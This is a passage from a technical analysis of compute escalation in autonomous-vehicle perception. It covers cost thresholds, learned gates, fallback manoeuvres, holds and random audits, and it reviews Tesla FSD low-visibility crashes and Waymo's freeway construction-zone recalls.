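That share is a poor guide to whether a stronger detector is worth using. When Pham and Ho swapped one detector for another that found nearly the same proportion of objects, 45–52% of the affected decisions got worse. With three clearly better detectors, 41–44% still got worse, but the improvements were much larger than the losses, and the swaps removed 31–37% of the braking loss. EneAD's change from cameras alone to cameras and lidar may be more like switching to a better detector than raising the resolution,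 so escalation could help EneAD more than the 850-scene result suggests.

The cost rule can allow for an imperfect strong setting. If the strong setting removes a share $r$ of the expected harm in hard scenes, the threshold becomes

$$p>\frac{O}{O+rU}.$$

With a cost ratio of 1 to 50 and $r=0.5$, the threshold rises from 2% to 3.8%. The combined estimate of 3.1% for the flooded underpass would then be too low to justify escalation.

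#### Choosing which frames to escalate

Simple warning signs did not identify which frames would benefit from escalation. Pham and Ho tested the lightweight detector's uncertainty and a measure of how critical the detected objects were. When 20% of frames could be escalated, neither signal beat random choice in any of the core settings. More computation therefore does not necessarily help on an uncertain frame, though these tests used a detector's uncertainty and so do not directly evaluate EneAD's dropout rule.

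Learned gates, which are small models that predict the decision value from the low-compute output, did better for braking. On 73 scenes from recordings that the gate had not trained on, it removed 7.0 percentage points more of the loss than random choice, with an interval from 4.0 to 9.9 points. Within each city, one gate beat random choice, but none did when Pham and Ho trained gates in Boston and tested them in Singapore, or the reverse. A company that tests a gate only on new drives in the city where it was trained could therefore greatly overestimate how well it will work elsewhere.

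The gate's training target also matters. Across 228 test scenes, a gate trained on decision value removed 12 to 16 points more of the loss than the same gate trained on measures of better detection. EneAD's difficulty labels come from a detection score, so they may have the same weakness. Which frames are most useful to escalate also depends on the software that makes the decisions. Escalation affected both the braking controller and a learned planner in 79 nuScenes frames, and in 40 of those it helped one and harmed the other.

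A gate also takes time to run. On the test computer, the full version took 19.35 milliseconds per nuScenes frame, so a budget of 20% of that time allowed 3.87 milliseconds of extra work per frame. One gate took 3.93 milliseconds to run, which left no time to escalate any frames. A smaller model took 0.65 milliseconds, which left enough time to escalate 16.6% of frames.

#### Limits of the benchmark

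Pham and Ho score each escalation as a single step, with the scene and the car's earlier actions fixed. In real driving, a needless brake changes what happens next, and a missed object may appear in the following frame. They therefore ran simulations in which a planner continued for eight seconds after one escalated step. In the 70 runs where this changed the loss, the single-step value predicted the direction of the change 57% of the time (interval 41% to 73%), so it may predict no better than chance.

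The detectors and controllers were also fixed. A controller that required stronger evidence before braking might react to fewer false detections. Pham and Ho tried a simple version of this, passing on only objects that the detector had found in three consecutive frames, but the share of harmful escalations changed by only 6.8 points at most. Even with both versions of the detector trained on nuScenes, 54% of the affected decisions still got worse.

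### Slowing down, other sensors, drivers and stopping

A car can also respond in ways that do not depend on a stronger detector. The table compares the options at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), using the gentle and hard braking rates from DEEP's controller (2.5 and 6 m/s²) and an assumed five seconds for a driver to take over.

| Response | Time needed | Distance travelled | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
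| Strongest perception setting | 0.02–0.08 s | 0.4–1.7 m | It misses the object too, or causes needless braking |
| Second sensor, already running | 0.05 s | 1 m | Both sensors miss the object |
| Slowing to 10 m/s | 4 s | 60 m | The object remains undetected |
| Handing over to a driver | 5 s | 100 m | The driver does not respond or misjudges the scene |
| Stopping gently | 8 s | 80 m | The car stands in a traffic lane |
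| Stopping hard | 3.3 s | 33 m | A following vehicle hits the car |

Changing the perception setting is the fastest response. Xia and colleagues keep all of EneAD's models in memory, so switching between them adds almost no delay. Using a second sensor is nearly as fast, but only if it is already running.

A second sensor helps less if it fails in the same scenes as the first. If a camera detector and a lidar detector each miss 10% of objects and their errors are independent, together they miss 1%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, together they miss 5.5%. Engineers often train both detectors on the same labelled recordings, so both could miss an unfamiliar object. A simpler check that treats any solid object in the lane as an obstacle, without having to recognise it, would avoid this problem.

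Slowing down makes a late detection less dangerous, although it does not help the car detect a strange object. With a reaction time of 0.4 seconds and hard braking, the car needs 41 metres to stop from 20 m/s and 12 metres from 10 m/s. If it first detects an object at 30 metres, it can therefore stop in time only at the lower speed.

UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, sets the minimum following distance as speed multiplied by a time gap, according to the text on Lexploria. If another vehicle cuts in, the automated car must restore that distance without harsh braking unless there is an emergency. Gradual slowing gives following drivers time to react, so it also suits an uncertain warning better than a sudden stop.

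A handover requires a driver who is available and understands the situation. According to the summary of Regulation 157 on MarkLines, the system must switch off other activities on the car's displays as soon as it asks the driver to take over, and must be able to stop the car if the driver does not respond. With driver-assistance systems, by contrast, the driver remains responsible throughout, according to EUR-Lex. The driver is therefore supposed to be watching already, but a late alert can still leave too little time to react.

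Nobody can take over in a driverless car, so its perception system needs a fallback that works without a human, such as slowing down and then stopping in a suitable place. The UN's vehicle regulation forum adopted rules for such cars on 24 June 2026, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports.

Stopping can create a new danger, for example in a tunnel or on a railway crossing. A draft amendment listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026) replaces "minimal risk manoeuvre" with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition". The new term is more accurate, since a stopped car may still be at considerable risk. Another 2026 amendment on GlobalAutoRegs lists redundancy, diverse systems and the removal of automated functions among the possible responses to a failure.

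The cost rule can help choose between these responses. The costs below are invented. Each response except the first includes the strongest perception setting.

| Response | Cost if easy | Cost if hard | Cheapest when $p$ is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the low-compute setting | 0 | 50 | below 3.8% |
| Strongest setting | 1 | 25 | 3.8–21% |
| Slow down as well | 5 | 10 | 21–44% |
| Stop as well | 12 | 1 | above 44% |

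A system built this way runs extra computation in response to weak evidence and brakes only when the evidence is stronger. It can also respond in stages, escalating at once and then slowing down if the next few frames do not resolve the uncertainty.

### Holding a cautious setting

A classifier may flag a difficult stretch of road in one frame and rate it easy in the next. A hold prevents the system from switching back too soon. The system escalates immediately but returns to a lower-compute setting only after several seconds without another flag.

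Suppose a hard stretch lasts ten seconds, the classifier runs once a second, and each run has an independent 30% chance of flagging the scene. If each flag turns on the strong setting for one second, the setting is on for three seconds of the stretch on average. If each flag keeps it on for five seconds, the average rises to 7.2 seconds.

The hold also makes false flags last longer. If 5% of easy scenes cause a false flag and the flags are independent, a five-second hold raises the share of easy driving in the strong setting from 5% to 23%. In DEEP's nuScenes measurements, the low-energy version used 54.6 millijoules per frame and the full version added 132.7, so the hold would raise average energy use from 61 to 85 millijoules per frame. The increase is smaller if false flags come in runs. If each run lasts ten seconds, the share rises only to 7%.

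EneAD's switching rate gives another rough estimate. Xia and colleagues report an average of 2.3 switches per kilometre in simulation and expect fewer on real roads. If half of those switches are to a less demanding setting, delaying each by five seconds adds about six seconds of more demanding perception per kilometre. At 20 metres per second, this is about 11% of the driving time.

Hard scenes also tend to cluster, so a strict short-term limit on escalations can cancel the benefit of a hold. When Pham and Ho capped the running number of escalations within each scene, their gate removed only 6.0% of the loss, down from 12.7%, partly because the cap cut off bursts of useful escalations. An energy limit averaged over a whole trip would cause less trouble, as long as the computer can stay cool during a long burst.

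A hold requires at least one flag to start, so if the classifier confidently rates every frame of a flooded underpass as level 1, the system never leaves the low-compute setting.

### Random checks of scenes rated easy

When the classifier confidently underestimates a scene's difficulty, its output gives no warning. Engineers can look for these errors by running the strong model on a random sample of scenes rated easy, regardless of the classifier's confidence, and comparing the results. UN News (2026) reports that new UN rules require manufacturers to monitor and report performance continuously after deployment. Random checks could supply some of this information.

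The checks use little energy. Based on DEEP's measurements, running the full version on 1% of easy frames adds an average of 1.3 millijoules per frame, or 2.4%. A car that processes ten frames a second would make 360 checks an hour.

A check rate this low gives one car little immediate protection. A car that spends five seconds in a flooded underpass processes 50 frames, and the chance that it checks at least one of them is $1-0.99^{50}$, or 39%. Across 1,000 similar drives, though, about 390 cars would check at least one frame, which is enough to reveal a systematic error. Each car can also start a hold when its check finds a missed object.

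Because the sample is random, engineers can estimate how often an easy rating is wrong. If they check 2,000 easy-rated scenes from separate drives and find that six are hard, the estimated error rate is 0.3%, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.1% to 0.7%. The underestimation rate is different because it measures the share of hard scenes that are rated easy. If 60,000 of 100,000 scenes get an easy rating and 0.3% of these are hard, the system misses 180 hard scenes. If it correctly escalates another 720, its underestimation rate is 180 of 900, or 20%.

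The strong model's answer cannot be treated as final. In DEEP's 85-scene braking test, escalating to the full version would change the loss in about 81 of 1,000 randomly checked frames, lowering it in 49 and raising it in 32. People, or a slower analysis away from the car, therefore have to review the disagreements before engineers use them as labels. This review is likely to cost far more than the computation.

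Engineers can reduce the work by checking unusual scenes more often. If the car checks 10% of scenes with high novelty scores and 1% of the others, each checked scene counts as 10 scenes in the first group and 100 in the second. This finds more of the rare errors and keeps the estimate unbiased, as long as every scene has some chance of being checked.

Such a comparison does not reveal objects that both settings miss. Recordings can sometimes reveal them, because an object that is unrecognisable at 60 metres may be clear at 15. Engineers can then trace the object back through the earlier frames and correct the labels in those frames.

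## Road incidents: systems that did not recognise a hard scene

Public records describe two deployed systems that failed to recognise a hard scene. Tesla's driver-assistance system kept driving in glare and other poor visibility and warned the driver too late or not at all. Waymo's driverless taxis drove into closed freeway lanes. Both cases support the concern that a car may drive with too little caution in a hard scene, but neither record shows that a learned difficulty classifier was the cause. Glare, fog and roadworks are also fairly common, so the cases are weaker evidence about unseen scenes.

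### Tesla's degradation detection system

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must watch the road and step in when necessary. FSD perceives the road only through cameras. Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021 and added a degradation detection system through a software update, according to *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), a summary by the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The system is meant to warn the driver when glare, fog or dust has made the camera images unreliable.

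This task is close to that of a scene classifier, because the system has to estimate how well the rest of the software can perceive the current scene. The main difference is that EneAD can switch to a model that also uses lidar, while a camera-only car's main fallback is handing control to the driver.

Even a correct warning can come too late. If the system takes three seconds to recognise fog and issue an alert, and the driver then takes five seconds to take control, a car at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) travels 240 metres before the driver is in control.

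### Nine crashes in poor visibility

NHTSA opened its investigation in October 2024 after reports of four crashes. The investigation covers about 2.4 million cars. By March 2026 the agency had identified nine crashes, in which one person died and another was hurt. In the crashes it reviewed, FSD either did not detect conditions that impaired its view, such as glare or particles in the air, or gave no alert until immediately before impact.

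Tesla's responses to the agency revealed some of these crashes, and in each of those FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The same glare may therefore have hidden the vehicle and gone undetected itself. That combination is especially dangerous for a system that relies on recognising its own limits.

The fatal crash happened in November 2023. Tesla reported it to the agency on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the degradation detection system the next day. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. It would not necessarily have prevented them, since an earlier alert helps only if the driver reacts in time. Nine crashes are also too few for a good estimate. If they were a random sample of such crashes, the share that the update might affect could be anywhere from about 7% to 70%.

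There may have been more than nine crashes. Tesla described limitations in its data and labelling that kept it from identifying crashes consistently, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. The records also leave out the drives on which the system recognised fog and warned the driver in time, so nobody outside Tesla can calculate how often the system fails.

### What the regulator asked Tesla

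In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage. Its *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, dated 2 July 2026, contains 24 numbered requests to Tesla. Several concern quantities that engineers would need to evaluate a scene classifier.

| What the agency requested | What the answer could reveal |
|---|---|
| Visibility conditions that the system cannot recognise | Whether Tesla knows of gaps in its coverage |
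| Number of training and test examples with fog, glare or dust | Whether these conditions were rare or absent in training |
| Counts of correct alarms, false alarms and misses | How often the system misses poor visibility |
| The confidence threshold that triggers each alert | Whether a more cautious threshold might have helped |
| Changes that reduced false detections and needless braking | Whether fewer false alarms led to more misses |
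| Reasons for changing an alert from red to yellow and removing its chime in 2024 | Whether drivers might overlook a correct warning |
| Monthly mileage in FSD and other driving modes | How common the crashes are per mile |

Some of the questions concern two pieces of software, Legacy Vision Failsafe and Vision Failsafe Ranker. Both are probably learned classifiers, since NHTSA requested their training data and classification thresholds. If so, the Tesla case is more relevant to the argument about scene classifiers than most road incidents are, although these classifiers would control warnings rather than the amount of computation.

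The agency asked for the number of examples of each condition, but it asked for error counts only as totals across all conditions. Those totals could hide frequent misses in a rare condition such as dust.

Neither document gives the system's confidence before any of the crashes. It is therefore unclear whether a lower alert threshold would have helped.

NHTSA describes glare, fog and airborne dust as relatively common. Tesla's training data probably included some fog and glare, though it may have lacked particular versions of these conditions, such as dust lit by a low sun. The crashes are therefore better evidence that a system can fail to recognise a hard scene than that it fails on new kinds of scene. They also suggest that making systems reliable on new kinds of scene would not be enough, because a system can fail to recognise that conditions are hard even when its engineers know those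 conditions well.

### Tesla's position

On an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla claimed that a new "direct photon-counting" method stops glare from reducing camera performance. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know which cars had it. Even if the method works as Tesla claims, it would probably help much less in fog and dust, which scatter or block light before it reaches the camera.

In the information request, NHTSA also quotes public statements and asks whether each is accurate. Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions", and Elon Musk, its chief executive, wrote that it "can operate in all conditions". In a footnote on its website, however, Tesla tells drivers that they must actively supervise FSD and that it does not make the car autonomous. NHTSA notes that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that visibility was too poor for FSD to handle, or that they were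 responsible for stepping in.

In another of the quoted posts, Tesla wrote that its fleet drives half a million miles every 3.5 minutes and that FSD can therefore react safely to any strange scenario, however rare. A huge fleet makes it more likely that some car has recorded a given scene, but the recording helps only if Tesla finds it, labels it correctly and trains on it. The labelling problems that Tesla described to the agency show that this is not automatic.

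The investigation was still under way in July 2026, and the agency was still referring to an "alleged defect". Tesla had until 12 August to reply, unless it got an extension. The agency also asked whether Tesla intended to file a recall for each relevant change to its software.

### Waymo's construction-zone recall

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, recalled 3,871 vehicles in June 2026. All had its fifth-generation driving system and could use freeways without a driver. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which contains Waymo's own account, lists 13 instances of vehicles entering freeway construction zones.

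| Date | Place | Cars | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 April | Phoenix | 1 | Drove past ramp closure signs into a planned construction zone |
| 19 April | Phoenix | 5 | Did the same |
| 18 May | San Francisco Bay Area | 7 | Drove between cones into lanes with active construction |

All 13 entries happened on three days. Cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same closure, so their errors are not independent, just as errors on neighbouring video frames are not. But a company that learns of the first wrong entry within minutes can keep its other cars away from that closure.

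Waymo attributes the defect to the cars failing to recognise the construction zone, wrongly giving priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. In Phoenix, the cars did not recognise the closure signs. For the Bay Area, Waymo names both causes but does not state how many of the seven cars each applied to. The form's separate field for describing the cause is blank.

The two causes need different remedies. If a car detects a line of cones but steers between them to avoid a lorry drifting into its lane, a scene classifier that correctly chose level 4 would not prevent the error, because the car had already detected the cones and then made the wrong decision. An earlier Waymo recall concerned a clearer case of a decision error. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), on faster roads a car might slow down but not stop after detecting a flooded lane that could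 be impassable.

Waymo's update addressed both causes. It improved recognition of construction zones and gave them higher priority over other hazards. It also made the car slow down when it detects that it may be in one, which is a sensible use of weak evidence. Waymo also changed its operations to allow more help from remote staff and to identify planned closures better. Knowing about closures in advance is especially useful because it does not depend on the car recognising the signs or cones. Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June, and by 29 June every vehicle capable of driverless operation had the new software.

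### More closed lanes in the autumn

The update did not solve the problem. Waymo's cars were involved in eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three on 9 November, as Rivers reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). In one case, on 5 November, three cars entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

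By then, Waymo's engineers knew that closed freeway lanes were a hazard. But closures differ in their signs, cones, lighting and lane layout, so a system may handle the closures in its training data and fail on a new combination. Alternatively, Waymo's system may have recognised the closures and again prioritised something else. The public accounts do not establish which explanation is right.

On 6 November a Waymo car tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic on Interstate 280. An officer had to swerve in front of it to slow it down. Police cars and busy freeways are familiar, but the police were driving in an unusual way, which a classifier that works on single images could easily miss.

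On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling their use there an imminent hazard to public safety. The restriction applies to both Waymo's deployment and driverless-testing permits, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. They had been available in five areas, Aguilar Prieto reports in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026). City rides continue, and Potter reports that Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained staff at the wheel.

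Waymo filed a second recall on 19 November, this time for 4,488 vehicles. It was still working on a remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), and at the end of the month the only measure was to keep the cars off freeways. Waymo loses a valuable service, but the restriction is a dependable fallback because it avoids the whole type of scene and does not require the car to recognise anything. Before it lifts the restriction, the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

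Claims Journal reports that the federal regulator is examining whether another Waymo fix, a software update, failed to stop the company's cars from illegally passing school buses, because most of the violations came after Waymo deployed it.

### Incidents and crash rates

Waymo argues that its cars are much safer than human drivers. Potter quotes its figures of 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes with injuries. A California State Assembly paper gives Waymo's total mileage from 2023 onwards as 61.5 million miles, and Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that the company now provides more than half a million rides a week.

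These figures are compatible with a serious weakness in closed lanes. For illustration, suppose 0.1% of a fleet's miles are near freeway closures and crashes are 20 times as frequent there as elsewhere. The overall crash rate is then

$$0.999+0.001\times 20=1.019$$

times the rate elsewhere. If the fleet has 82% fewer crashes than human drivers overall, removing the extra danger at closures would raise this only to about 82.3%. An average over all driving can thus barely register a problem that is very dangerous to the people working on those roads.

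None of Waymo's 11 closed-lane incidents in the autumn led to a collision or injury, so they do not appear in crash statistics. This is only partly reassuring. Even if the incidents were independent, 11 without a collision would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a collision risk of up to 24% in each. Several happened together, so they are weaker evidence than 11 independent incidents would be.

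How reliably the cars recognise closed lanes is also unclear, because that depends on how many closures they met. At half a million rides a week, Waymo provided about 2.9 million rides between 1 October and 9 November, which works out to one incident per 260,000 rides. But most of these rides probably never came near a freeway closure. The cars failed at about 0.04% of closures if 1% of rides met one, and at about 4% if only 0.01% did.

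The public figures for Tesla allow even less of a comparison. The fleet drives half a million miles every 3.5 minutes, or about 200 million miles a day, but this includes cars that people drive themselves. The nine crashes should be compared only with the miles FSD drove in glare, fog or dust. The monthly mileage that NHTSA requested would separate FSD from manual driving, but not foggy roads from clear ones. A fair comparison with human drivers would also need mileage and crash counts for each kind of visibility.
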